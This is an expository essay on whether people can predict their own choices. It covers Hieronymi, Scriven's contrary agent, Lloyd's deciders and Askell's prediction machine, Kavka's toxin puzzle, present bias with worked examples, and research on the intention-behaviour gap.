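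Kant wanted to reconcile science with freedom, and argued that science cannot give us knowledge of the activity of the rational will. Many later philosophers dropped his metaphysics but kept the idea that we see ourselves from two standpoints. A person predicts what she will do from one standpoint and decides what to do from the other. On this view, she has to ignore her predictions while she decides, or at least can't regard the outcome as certain from the standpoint of decision.

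Hieronymi replaces the two standpoints with two questions and separates them by the reasons that bear on each, much as Anscombe separated intentions from predictions. A tennis player can ask whether she will lose a match, which depends on how good her opponent is, or whether *to* lose it, which depends on what she would gain. She can keep both questions in mind, and might even throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. Ratoff (2024) takes the opposite extreme from Levi and argues that there is only one question, because practical reasoning is just predicting from evidence what one will do.

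Hieronymi then distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is out of a person's control. Someone might have a genetic condition that carries a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness, with no way to change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in deciding whether to have the illness. In a happy case, the outcome is certain only because the person is certain how she will decide. She would be mistaken to treat it as something that would happen whatever she decided.

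A defender of the two standpoints can reply that someone who is certain she will marry her partner has already decided to. To answer this, Hieronymi needs an example of someone who is certain what she will decide before she has decided, and she offers two.

In the first case, a woman is wondering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend, so she is confident too. But the decision is complicated, and she does not yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction can only grow, so she never has to set it aside in order to decide.

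In the second example, someone who keeps skipping her morning walk pays neuroscientists to ensure that she will decide to go at half past seven every day. One cold morning, she looks at the weather and the warm coffee and decides to stay on the couch, though she is still sure that the scientists will somehow change her mind. At half past seven she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk," and goes. Her prediction did not get her off the couch, because she still had to decide to go, but it did not prevent her from deciding either.

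Neither example clearly combines certainty with a decision that is the person's own. The woman who may adopt a child is plainly making her own decision, but a friend's word normally justifies confidence, not certainty. The neuroscientists can provide certainty, but a critic may say that the decision is then theirs. Hieronymi would answer that the woman in their example still walks because she decides to, for reasons she finds good enough at the time. That may be enough for the walk to be intentional, but not clearly enough for it to be up to her.

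The examples also conflict with Levi's weaker thesis, that a person who is choosing must regard each option as something she might still take. Hieronymi thinks the person need only regard the outcome as depending on her decision, which seems right for most ordinary reasoning. A parent can decide to stay with a small child by a canal because she sees that leaving the child alone would be terrible, without ever thinking that she might leave. She only needs to know what would happen if she left.

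The technical side of the dispute is harder to settle. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome given an act divides the probability of both together by the probability of the act. If the parent gives leaving a probability of 0, the formula divides by 0 and yields no answer, so a decision theory that relies on it cannot compare leaving with staying. Decision theorists can avoid this problem by asking what an act would cause. The problem may be a reason to change the formula rather than for the parent to doubt herself.

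Hieronymi's argument succeeds against the claim that people have to lose sight of their predictions to decide. The friend's testimony is enough for this, since if that claim were true, high confidence would be as distracting as certainty. Her case against the claim about certainty is good but less secure, because it depends on how much control the woman with the neuroscientists has. Her argument barely affects Kant's own position, since he was trying to explain how a will could be free in a world that science describes, and she doesn't offer another explanation.

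Her account also describes the professor better. His trouble is that he has one view of what he should do and another of what he will do, and he can't rely on his later self to act on the first. Predicting his own behavior isn't itself the problem, because people rely on such predictions when they take on something hard because they know their resolve will hold. Hieronymi calls his trouble an ordinary weakness of will and recommends working around it. He could make a bet that would lose him a lot of money if he missed the deadline, or he could decline the invitation. Just resolving harder would be irresponsible, because other people would suffer much of the harm if he failed.

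She keeps one part of the older view, which is that predicting what you will do, however confidently, is different from deciding to do it. The runner always runs on mild, light mornings, so on such a morning she can be almost sure that she is about to get up. But if she lies there waiting for her prediction to come true instead of deciding to get up, she will be late for her friend.

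## Are some choices unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about the agent?

Suppose the runner wakes in a contrary mood on a mild, light morning, and her friend messages her, "You'll run today." The runner goes back to sleep. If the message had been "You'll stay in bed," she would have got up to prove her friend wrong. While this mood lasts, any definite prediction about the run that her friend sends her will be false, however well the friend knows her.

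The friend can still make a correct prediction if the runner never learns of it. She can send the runner "You'll run today" and seal "She'll stay in bed" in an envelope. But there is also an argument that some choices can't be predicted, even secretly, by someone who knows everything about the agent.

### Scriven's contrary agent

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) calls a person contrapredictive if she cares more about defying a forecast than about which option she gets. The woman in the café values soup at 10 and pie at 8. If she also values proving a forecaster wrong at 3, a forecast of soup makes pie worth 11 to her, so she orders pie. A forecast of pie makes soup worth 13, so she orders soup. The same happens whenever she values proving the forecaster wrong at more than 2, the difference between the two dishes.

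Scriven adds that she knows everything the forecaster is relying on, and has time to work out what it implies before she orders. Then nobody has to tell her the forecast:

1. Suppose the forecaster's information implies that she will order pie.
2. She has the same information, so she reaches the same conclusion.
3. She therefore orders soup.
4. The information implied something false, so some of it must have been false.

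So even complete and accurate information about her can't imply a forecast of her order. Scriven thinks this is a much deeper problem than having to keep a forecast secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

Scriven thinks her order has causes, and that someone could explain it afterwards by exact laws. She could also make herself hard to predict by tossing a coin, but his argument does not depend on chance. He concludes that determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, does not imply that everything is predictable.

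Reversing the forecast would not help the forecaster, because the woman in the café would work out the reversed forecast too and defy it.

### Who finishes first?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that Scriven tacitly assumes the forecaster and the agent can both have enough time and computing power at once. The forecaster needs enough to do the forecast properly, since otherwise its failure doesn't show that the choice is unpredictable in principle. The agent needs enough to copy the forecaster's calculation.

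Suppose the forecaster and the agent can each predict the other only by following the other's calculation step by step. If the forecaster can manage a million steps and the agent two million, the agent can reproduce the forecast and defy it. But the forecaster then fails because she cannot follow the agent's whole calculation. If a faster computer lets her manage ten million steps, she finishes the forecast, and the agent runs out of time before working out what it is. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race in which no pair of arsenals would satisfy both countries.

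Lewis and Richardson accept that for any forecaster, there could be an agent she cannot predict. Scriven needs an agent whom no possible forecaster can predict, and that does not follow, just as every number has a larger one but no number is larger than all the others. Scriven could imagine an agent who can delay choosing for as long as the agent's own calculation takes. But if the forecaster may also take as long as she likes, neither can finish without letting the other finish too, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

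Their reply seems right, so Scriven has not shown that a sealed forecast must fail. But the reply does not help the runner's friend, because someone who reads a forecast on her phone does not need to calculate it.

### Does the chooser have to believe the forecast?

The British physicist Donald MacKay thought even a correct sealed forecast had a peculiar status. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can see everything in a man's brain and calculate what the man is about to decide. If the man read and believed the scientist's description, his brain would change and the description would be out of date.

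MacKay allows that the scientist can sometimes correct for the effect of reading the description. If it describes the man's breathing, the excitement of reading it may make him breathe faster, but the scientist can look for a description that will be accurate once the man has read it. MacKay thinks this is impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description, because that part would already have to be in the state that reading the description was going to produce.

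MacKay concludes that the description is valid for the scientist but is not "the truth," because anyone would be right to believe the truth. But a statement can be true even if a particular person would be wrong to believe it. "She has no idea that we're giving her a party" can be true, although she would make it false by believing it. Scriven also saw no need to deny that there is a single true account of what a person will do.

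A more modest version of MacKay's claim is that a person need not accept a forecast of her free choice until she has chosen, because the scientist worked it out for someone who had not heard the forecast. This is plausible for the runner in her contrary mood. But if a waiter tells the woman in the café that she will have soup, she may laugh, read the whole menu and still order soup. Hearing the forecast would have changed her brain but not her order, and she would have been right to believe the waiter.

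### Announcing a forecast that comes true

MacKay's breathing example suggests that a forecaster might allow for the effect of her announcement. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, explored this possibility in a 1954 paper on election forecasts. When a forecast shows a candidate certain to win, some voters may desert him and others may join him. Simon argued that a pollster who knows how voters will react can, in principle, still publish an accurate forecast.

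The same mathematics applies to the runner. Suppose her friend announces a probability *p* that she will run, and let *f*(*p*) be the chance that she runs after hearing it. The announcement is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose also that *f* is continuous, so a tiny change in *p* never makes her chance of running jump. When *p* is 0, *f*(*p*) can't be lower than *p*, and when *p* is 1, it can't be higher. So as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since it can't jump over zero, it must equal zero at some value of *p*, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

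For example, suppose the runner is only mildly contrary, and *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

| Her friend announces | Chance that she runs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 56.25% | 56.25% |

The last row comes from solving *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives 1.6*p* = 0.9, so *p* = 0.5625. The announcement is accurate, but it doesn't much help a friend decide whether to set out.

An accurate announcement is no longer guaranteed if the runner's response has a sharp threshold. Suppose the runner always runs if the announced chance of running is below 50 per cent and always stays in bed otherwise. Any announcement below 50 per cent makes the true chance 100 per cent, and any other announcement makes it 0, so no announcement is accurate.

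Scriven argued that elections can have such a threshold, because the forecast winner changes at 50 per cent. Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote without a forecast, but would lose 5 points if a pollster predicted that he would win. A forecast above 50 per cent then leaves him with 47, and any other forecast leaves him with 52, so no published figure can be right. If he would have got 56 per cent without a forecast, the pollster could correctly announce 51.

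Simon's result is more useful for crowds than for individuals. A vote share can change by small amounts as people change their minds. But if each announcement determines whether the runner will run, her chance of running is always 0 or 1, and it can change only by jumping from one to the other. The result then guarantees an accurate announcement only if she would do the same thing whatever her friend announced.

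Even if people respond continuously to a forecast, the forecaster has to know how they will respond. Finding out how strongly people react to forecasts takes experiments, and psychologists have measured what happens when researchers merely ask people to predict their own behaviour.

### The halting problem and Lloyd's deciders

A contrary agent also appears in a central proof in computer science. In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could use it to build a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When the contrary program is given its own text, it runs forever if the prediction is that it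 will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so the checker cannot exist.

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applies this reasoning to decisions. He treats a person as a "decider" who answers a question yes or no, or never reaches an answer. No general method can predict the outcome in every case. Since people rarely deliberate forever, Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit, and counts silence at the deadline as a no.

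His proof for these deciders uses a diagonal argument. He numbers the deciders and the questions and writes the answers in a grid.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Contrary decider | no | no | yes |

The contrary decider reverses the answers in bold, so it disagrees with every numbered decider about at least one question. Suppose some method could find any answer in the grid within the time limit. The contrary decider could use it and still answer in time, so it would have its own number and row. But on the question with its own number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer to find an answer than the decider takes to give it.

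Lloyd assumes that decisions follow rules that a computer could simulate in principle, and his first result also assumes unlimited time and memory. More importantly, both results concern methods that have to work for every decider and every question. They show that any given method will fail on some decisions, but not that it will fail on a particular person's next decision. If a decider always says yes, anyone who knows this can predict her answers instantly. Lloyd also notes that methods that may make mistakes can keep improving, although they can never stop failing altogether.

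He goes further and concludes that a decider cannot know what she will decide without effectively simulating the whole process. His own lunches are a counterexample. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his brain, and he could have known too by remembering what he had ordered before.

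Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine an emotional cook who could make any of thousands of breakfasts. Scientists scan him and his flat overnight, then lock the data in a safe with a powerful computer that calculates what he will make. If he makes an omelette in memory of his late wife, the computer may produce that answer before breakfast or a week later. Krumm and Müller argue that the delay makes no difference to whether he chose freely, so Lloyd's limit on speed cannot settle that question.

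They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce the cook's thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. They conjecture, but have not proved, that for most processes a universal computer has to reproduce the steps, however long it takes. If they are right about the cook, his forecaster is much like Bergson's Paul, who could predict Peter's decision only by living Peter's life. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink doubts that human decisions are normally so hard to predict without reproducing the steps.

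### Askell's prediction machine

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that if agents are free to choose, it may not always be possible to predict what they will do, even with full information about them and no randomness in how they decide. Her claim differs from Levi's thesis about an agent's credences while deciding because it covers other people's predictions as well as the agent's own, and it allows that many predictions succeed.

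Her example is Bob, who does the opposite of what any forecast he sees makes more likely. A machine predicts him with 99 per cent accuracy when he has not seen its forecast. Researchers then ask it what he will do if they show him its answer. Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- some process accurately predicts what every process will do;
- some process always defies the prediction it receives about itself;
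- the two can run together, with one supplying the prediction that the other defies.

Turing's proof is a reason to give up the assumption about accurate prediction. In time travel stories, people usually give up the assumption about defiance instead, and conclude that nobody can go back and kill her own grandfather. If we gave up the assumption that the machine and Bob can be brought together, we would have to accept that they could never meet, perhaps because the machine broke down every time, and we have no independent reason to expect that.

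Askell finds it hard to believe that Bob could not defy a forecast he had just read, so she is inclined to accept that prediction has a limit here. She also thinks this limit may not matter much, because the forecast affects the choice it predicts.

Freedom does not seem to create the limit, since a simple lamp can have the same effect. An electrician could wire it to light up when a forecaster presses a button marked "dark" and stay dark when she presses "light." The forecaster can never press the right button, but anyone watching her knows what the lamp will do. Similarly, an observer who sees what the machine shows Bob can predict him perfectly, as long as he is not trying to defy that observer too. Scriven noted that a contrary person with two options can defy only one forecaster at a time, since two forecasters who disagree can't both be wrong.

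### Unpredictable to whom?

Lloyd's lunch, the runner's contrary mood and a choice left to chance are all hard to predict, but in different ways. If someone uses a quantum device to choose between soup and pie, most physicists think that nothing settles the result in advance.

| Choice | Can the chooser predict it? | Can an onlooker predict it in secret? | Can an onlooker announce a correct prediction? |
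|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's lunch | He felt that he couldn't | Yes | Probably |
| The contrary runner's morning | Only if she knows what she will hear | Yes, if the onlooker knows what she will hear | No |
| A choice left to a quantum device | Only the odds | Only the odds | Only the odds |

Only the last choice is undetermined. Even if everything had a sufficient cause, Lloyd's wife and the runner's friend could still know things about them that they did not know themselves. An undetermined choice can still be easy to predict. If the device picks soup 99 times in 100, an onlooker who predicts soup will nearly always be right.

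Being unpredictable doesn't make these choices freer. Fink argues that a decision doesn't become less free when an observer gets better at forecasting it, and that a random event in the brain at the critical moment would weaken a person's claim to have made the decision herself. The runner's contrariness doesn't give her much independence either, because on such a morning her friend can get her to run by texting, "You'll stay in bed."

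## Can an intention formed now settle a later choice?

The runner would presumably rather get herself out of bed than depend on a friend's text messages. She decided on Sunday so that she wouldn't have to decide again when the alarm rang. But on Monday she can still go back to sleep. Philosophers disagree about whether Sunday's decision gives her any reason to get up that she would otherwise lack. Economists have measured how much people's preferences change between making a plan and carrying it out.

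### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will reach your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

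The million is hard to win because by tomorrow afternoon you will either have it or not, and drinking won't affect which. You will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink, and you can see this tonight. Planning to intend now and change your mind in the morning doesn't help, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

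Kavka concludes that people can't intend to do something just because they would be paid to intend it, any more than they can believe something just because they would be paid to believe it. An intention depends on reasons for doing the intended act, and the million dollars is a reason only for having the intention.

However, people do sometimes form intentions for other reasons. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* mentions someone who decides between two options now so that she can stop thinking about them and get on with something important. Unlike someone offered the toxin, she may have no strong reason against the option she picks. Kavka's claim is most plausible when a person has substantial reasons not to act, as with the toxin.

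### Gauthier on carrying out a good plan

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that a rational person could win the money and would then drink the toxin. Suppose she values the million at 100 and the illness at −1. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth 99, and never forming the intention is worth 0. Winning the money without drinking would be worth 100, but she can't plan to do that, because if she plans not to drink, she doesn't intend to drink. The best plan she can choose therefore includes drinking, and Gauthier thinks this makes it rational to drink when the time comes.

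Gauthier also gives a more realistic example, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's, and both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking his word. If he always does what will be best for him from that moment on, he won't return the help. The neighbour knows this, so each of them harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that this way of deciding can't be the rational one, since it makes the farmer's life go worse.

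Gauthier thinks people should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never committed themselves to it. This usually rules out carrying out a threat that has failed, because the person would have been better off not making it. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) describes a consequence of Gauthier's earlier, less cautious view. A man on a desert island makes himself ignore all threats so that his companion, who has a bomb, can't enslave him. The companion then threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it would be rational for the man to refuse, even though he knows they will both die.

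Gauthier defends drinking the toxin by arguing that spending a night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth would be worth it if that convinced the billionaire, and that simply making up your mind would achieve the same result without the bad night. But the straps work by taking away the choice. Someone who has only made up their mind still has to choose in the morning, and needs a reason to drink. The farmer's case is more persuasive, but perhaps because he owes his neighbour something, which is the kind of moral reason Gauthier tries to leave out. That reason is missing from the toxin case, where nobody is waiting for help.

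### Bratman and regret

Bratman agrees with Kavka about the toxin but wants to explain why it can still be rational to stick to a plan when tempted. His answer, which he developed in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention (1998)*, is to ask how the person will feel afterwards. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) divide his test into two conditions:

- if she sticks to the plan, she will be glad at the end that she did;
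- if she abandons it, she will regret it at the end.

The plan to drink the toxin fails this test. After drinking it, you would be ill, with a million dollars you could have kept without drinking. But many ordinary plans pass. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone who likes to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. Halfway through the meal, she would rather have a second glass, just this once, but she knows she will later regret it if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses. Bratman thinks this knowledge can make it rational to refuse, even though she ranks drinking higher at that moment.

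If Gauthier is right, deciding to do something can make the act predictable even when the person will gain nothing by doing it. On Bratman's view, someone who knows that you are rational should expect you not to drink the toxin. Bratman's view seems better for the toxin case. It also explains why the runner, who will probably be glad on Monday afternoon that she ran, has a better chance than you do of keeping to her plan.

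### When preferences reverse

The runner's view of running changes, whereas your view of the toxin stays the same from midnight to the afternoon. In 1955 the American economist Robert Strotz explained how such a change could happen without any new information. If a person discounts later payoffs by the same fraction for every day of delay, a plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. With any other pattern of discounting, she may abandon the plan even though everything turns out as she expected.

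The American psychiatrist George Ainslie found that people and other animals often discount in another way. In his account, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. One such formula divides the reward by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and someone can have a reward of 4 on one day or a reward of 10 three days later. Ten days before the earlier reward, the two are worth 4/11 and 10/14 to her, or about 0.36 and 0.71, so she prefers to wait for the larger one. When the earlier reward arrives, they are worth 4 and 2.5, so she takes the smaller one.

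Economists often use a simpler model, known as present bias, which counts immediate payoffs in full and multiplies all later ones by a number *b* between 0 and 1. Suppose running gives the runner a payoff of −6 on the day and 8 afterwards, staying in bed gives her 0, and her *b* is 0.5.

1. On Sunday, both the cost and the benefit are in the future. The plan is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1, so she plans to run.
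2. At seven on Monday, the cost is immediate and the benefit is still to come. Running is worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, so she stays in bed.

She is sincere on Sunday, and by Monday she has learned nothing new about running. On Sunday, *b* multiplies every part of the plan, so it can't make a good plan look bad. It affects only what she does on Monday.

Whether she can predict this depends on what she believes her own *b* is. She expects to run if she believes it is above 0.75, because 8 times that number is then more than 6.

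| What she thinks her *b* is | What she expects running to be worth at seven | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | She will run |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | She will run |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | She will stay in bed |
| 0.5 | −2 | She will stay in bed |

So she must believe her *b* is below 0.75 to predict that she will stay in bed. In the second row, she knows that she gives too much weight to the present but underestimates by how much, so her prediction for Monday is still wrong.

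### Gym members and unpleasant tasks

Gyms are useful for studying such mistakes because people choose a contract in advance and the gym records their visits. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 per visit. They each missed out on about $600 in savings over their membership.

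Gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but actual attendance was 4.17. This counts against the explanation that members knew themselves well and chose a flat fee so that they wouldn't have to pay for each visit. Members with monthly contracts were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than those with annual contracts, even though they were paying extra to be able to leave at any time. On average, more than two full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that people overestimate either their future self-control or how efficiently they will get things done. The records can't easily distinguish a member who lacked the willpower to go from one who wrongly expected to be less busy.

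Laboratory experiments can control how busy people are. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when they had to do them immediately, which gave an estimated *b* of 0.83, where 1 would mean no present bias. Their predictions of their own later choices implied that they understood no more than 24 per cent of this bias, and another version of the paper put the figure between 9 and 18 per cent. Even at 24 per cent, they would have behaved as if *b* were 0.83 but predicted as if it were about 0.96.

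With a *b* of 0.83, the runner would get up, since 0.83 × 8 is 6.64 and the effort of running is only 6. If a cold morning raised the effort to 7, she would still plan to run, and if she thought her *b* was 0.96, she would expect to, since 0.96 × 8 is 7.68. But she would stay in bed, because 6.64 is less than 7. A bias of this size mostly affects close decisions, which may be why people can have it for years without noticing.

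The size of the bias depends on what people are choosing and how researchers ask. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, found very little inconsistency when people chose between payments on different dates, and considerably more when they chose when to work. This makes sense, because people don't enjoy money until they spend it. In many experiments, participants also know that each choice has only a small chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) estimated *b* at 0.895 when each choice had a 10 per cent chance of counting, but at 0.281 when it was certain to count. If this working-paper result holds up, the usual experiments greatly understate how strongly people favour the present when the work is really about to start.

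Researchers also disagree about how much of the bias people foresee. In an online experiment, Cerrone (2026) found that participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the present and predicted they would choose 10 per cent fewer, so they foresaw most of their bias. The estimates may differ partly because earlier studies, unlike Cerrone's, assumed that people are equally biased about money and effort. In Fedyk's experiment, people showed almost no awareness of their own present bias but expected it in others.

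### Penalties and precedents

If the runner knows that she will prefer to stay in bed, she can attach a penalty to staying there. Suppose she agrees on Sunday to pay her friend on the doorstep if she doesn't run. Running is worth −2 to her at seven, so an immediate penalty of more than 2 is enough to get her up. If the friend collects the money at the end of the month, the penalty has to be more than 4, because she will discount it by half.

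This works only if she predicts herself fairly accurately. If she thinks her *b* is 1, she sees no need for a penalty. If she thinks it is 0.6, she expects running to be worth −1.2 and may decide that a penalty of 1.5 is enough. On Monday running is worth −2 to her, so she stays in bed and pays the 1.5. Partial self-knowledge has left her worse off than none, because without a penalty she would have stayed in bed and paid nothing. A larger penalty would be safer, but she would also have to pay it if she woke with a fever.

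Ainslie thinks people can often manage without outside penalties by adopting personal rules. He compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate than if both cheat. When the runner stays in bed, she gets evidence that she will stay in bed on similar mornings. Each later self then has less reason to make an effort, because it will probably be wasted.

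In the example, today's run on its own is worth −2 to her, and each future run is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 to her now. If running today would lead her to run on three later mornings when she otherwise wouldn't, today's run is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so she gets up. Two extra runs would only make her indifferent.

Her prediction of her own behavior now helps determine what she does. If she is already certain that she will run for the rest of the week, or that she won't, whatever she does today, then today's choice affects only today's run. The rule has the most force when she is unsure and today's choice could change her prediction. This also explains why people look for exceptions. If she can convince herself that the morning after a birthday party doesn't count, she can stay in bed without expecting to do it again on Tuesday.

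Ainslie warns that personal rules have drawbacks. As a person's choices become more regular, they may become less satisfying. A runner who gets up only to protect her record may stop enjoying the run, and her enjoyment was part of why it was worth 8 to her.

### Not reopening the question

The philosopher Richard Holton puts less weight on changing incentives than on not thinking about them. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as an intention formed to withstand inclinations a person expects to have later. He thinks weakness of will is giving up such resolutions too easily. On this view, the runner can be weak-willed even if she does what she thinks best at the time, because temptation often changes what a person thinks best. At half past six, she may sincerely conclude that sleep matters more than exercise.

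If so, thinking it over again in bed is likely to make things worse. Holton recommends that she not reconsider. She can still remind herself of the resolution and her reasons for it, as long as she doesn't treat the question as open. Sartre's gambler found that remembering his resolution did not hold him back, but Holton could reply that he had already started to reconsider it by then.

The runner knew about the cold, the dark and the warm bed on Sunday, and she made her resolution because of them. Refusing to reconsider can look irrational, because it seems to shut out reasons that might show she is about to make a mistake, but she has already considered these reasons. Ice on the road that nobody forecast would be a reason she had not considered.

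Suppose she has resolved to run on each of a hundred mornings. On ninety of them nothing unexpected happens, and each run is worth 8 − 6 = 2. On the other ten there is ice, and each run is worth −12 because she may fall.

- If she reconsiders every morning, her present bias keeps her in bed every time, and she gains nothing.
- If she never reconsiders, she gains 180 on the ordinary mornings and loses 120 on the icy ones, which leaves 60.
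- If she reconsiders only when she learns something new, she gains 180.

The last habit is the best of the three, and it doesn't require her to ignore a good reason to stay in bed. Bratman similarly defends such habits by pointing to their results over time.

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart's complaint about "rule worship" raises a harder problem. If a person can see that breaking a rule would be better this time, why should she follow it just because following it is usually better? The runner can avoid this question by habitually not reconsidering, but if she does reconsider and decides she would rather stay in bed, she needs another reason to get up.

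Bratman therefore gives a past plan only a limited advantage. If the person has no reason to distrust how she made the plan, she should keep to it unless she has a good enough reason to change it. A clear present preference is normally reason enough, but not if she knows she will regret acting on it. He adds that a policy organises a person's life over time, whereas wanting a second glass just this once affects only the present moment, so the policy has a better claim to represent what she stands for.

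The appeal to regret is doubtful because people can regret the wrong things. A man who has resolved to work every weekend may become so devoted to his job that he is glad he never visited his brother. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self (2010)* rejects Bratman's version of the test and asks instead whether a person can trust the self who made the commitment. This seems right when someone decides late at night, after three drinks, to run a marathon. That plan deserves little trust, even if the runner would later be proud of it. Hinchman (2015) suggests that someone who follows through is "swept along" by a story she has already begun to take part in. This describes what it is like to get up without arguing with oneself, but people can also be swept along by bad plans.

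The view of running she holds on Sunday may still be wrong. The calculations count the run as a gain of 2 (8 − 6) because that is how she values it in advance, when she may underestimate how much she likes her bed. If she has made the same resolution on thirty Sundays and broken it every Monday, she has good reason to ask whether she really wants to be a person who runs before work, and she should probably ask on a Sunday afternoon, when she isn't in bed.

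## How often do people do what they say they will do?

Someone who has broken the same resolution thirty times can consult that record, but most people who hear a plan don't know the planner's record. They can still ask how often people in general follow through. Psychologists usually study this by asking people how strongly they intend to do something, such as exercise or give blood, and checking later whether they did it. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, a summary of this research, Sheeran and Webb (2016) estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions.

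### Correlation and influence

In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of other studies. Across the 422 studies they covered, the average correlation between what people intended and what they later did was 0.53. Squaring this correlation shows that about 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour is associated with variation in intentions (McDermott, 2016). The link is weaker for exercise. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41, which corresponds to about 17 per cent of the variation.

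These figures are respectable for psychology, and intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes, beliefs about risk or personality do. But a correlation doesn't show how much a person's behaviour would change if her intention changed. Suppose a woman who has run for years intends to run this week and does, while her neighbour, who has never run, doesn't intend to and doesn't. Their intentions match their behaviour perfectly. If the neighbour then decides to run on her doctor's advice, she may still stay at home, because she lacks the habit and good knees that mostly explain why the first woman runs.

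In experiments, strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour, but by less than it changes their intentions. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of randomly chosen participants and compared them with the rest. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had stronger intentions than about 75 per cent of the untreated group, but did more than only about 64 per cent of them. With no effect, both figures would be 50 per cent. For exercise, McDermott cites a rise of 0.45 in intentions and only 0.15 in behaviour.

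Even the smaller numbers may overstate the effect of intentions on behaviour. A programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how to do it or introduce them to others who exercise, and either could itself change what they do.

### Those who intend to act and don't

Exercise researchers also sort people into four groups by whether they intended to exercise and whether they did. The following shares come from a 2023 analysis that pooled 25 samples with about 29,600 people in total.

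| Group | Share of everyone |
|---|---|
| Intended to exercise and did | 38.7% |
| Intended to exercise and didn't | 33.0% |
| Didn't intend to exercise and didn't | 26.0% |
| Didn't intend to exercise but did | 4.2% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because the researchers estimated each one separately. Overall, 47.6 per cent of the people who intended to exercise did not. This is close to the 46 per cent that Rhodes and de Bruijn found ten years earlier in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013).

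Almost all the mismatches come from people who intended to exercise and didn't, so a "no" is a much better forecast than a "yes." About 42 per cent of everyone exercised, compared with a little over half of those who intended to and about 14 per cent of those who didn't intend to. Learning that someone intends to exercise therefore raises her chance of doing it by only about ten percentage points. It is not surprising that a "no" is more reliable, because people don't have to remember to do anything in order to stay inactive.

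The four groups are crude, because a person who plans five exercise sessions and manages four can count as a failure, just like someone who does none. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, raise the more basic objection that most of this research compares different people. It shows that people who intend to exercise more than others tend to do so, but not that any one person exercises more in the weeks when she intends to.

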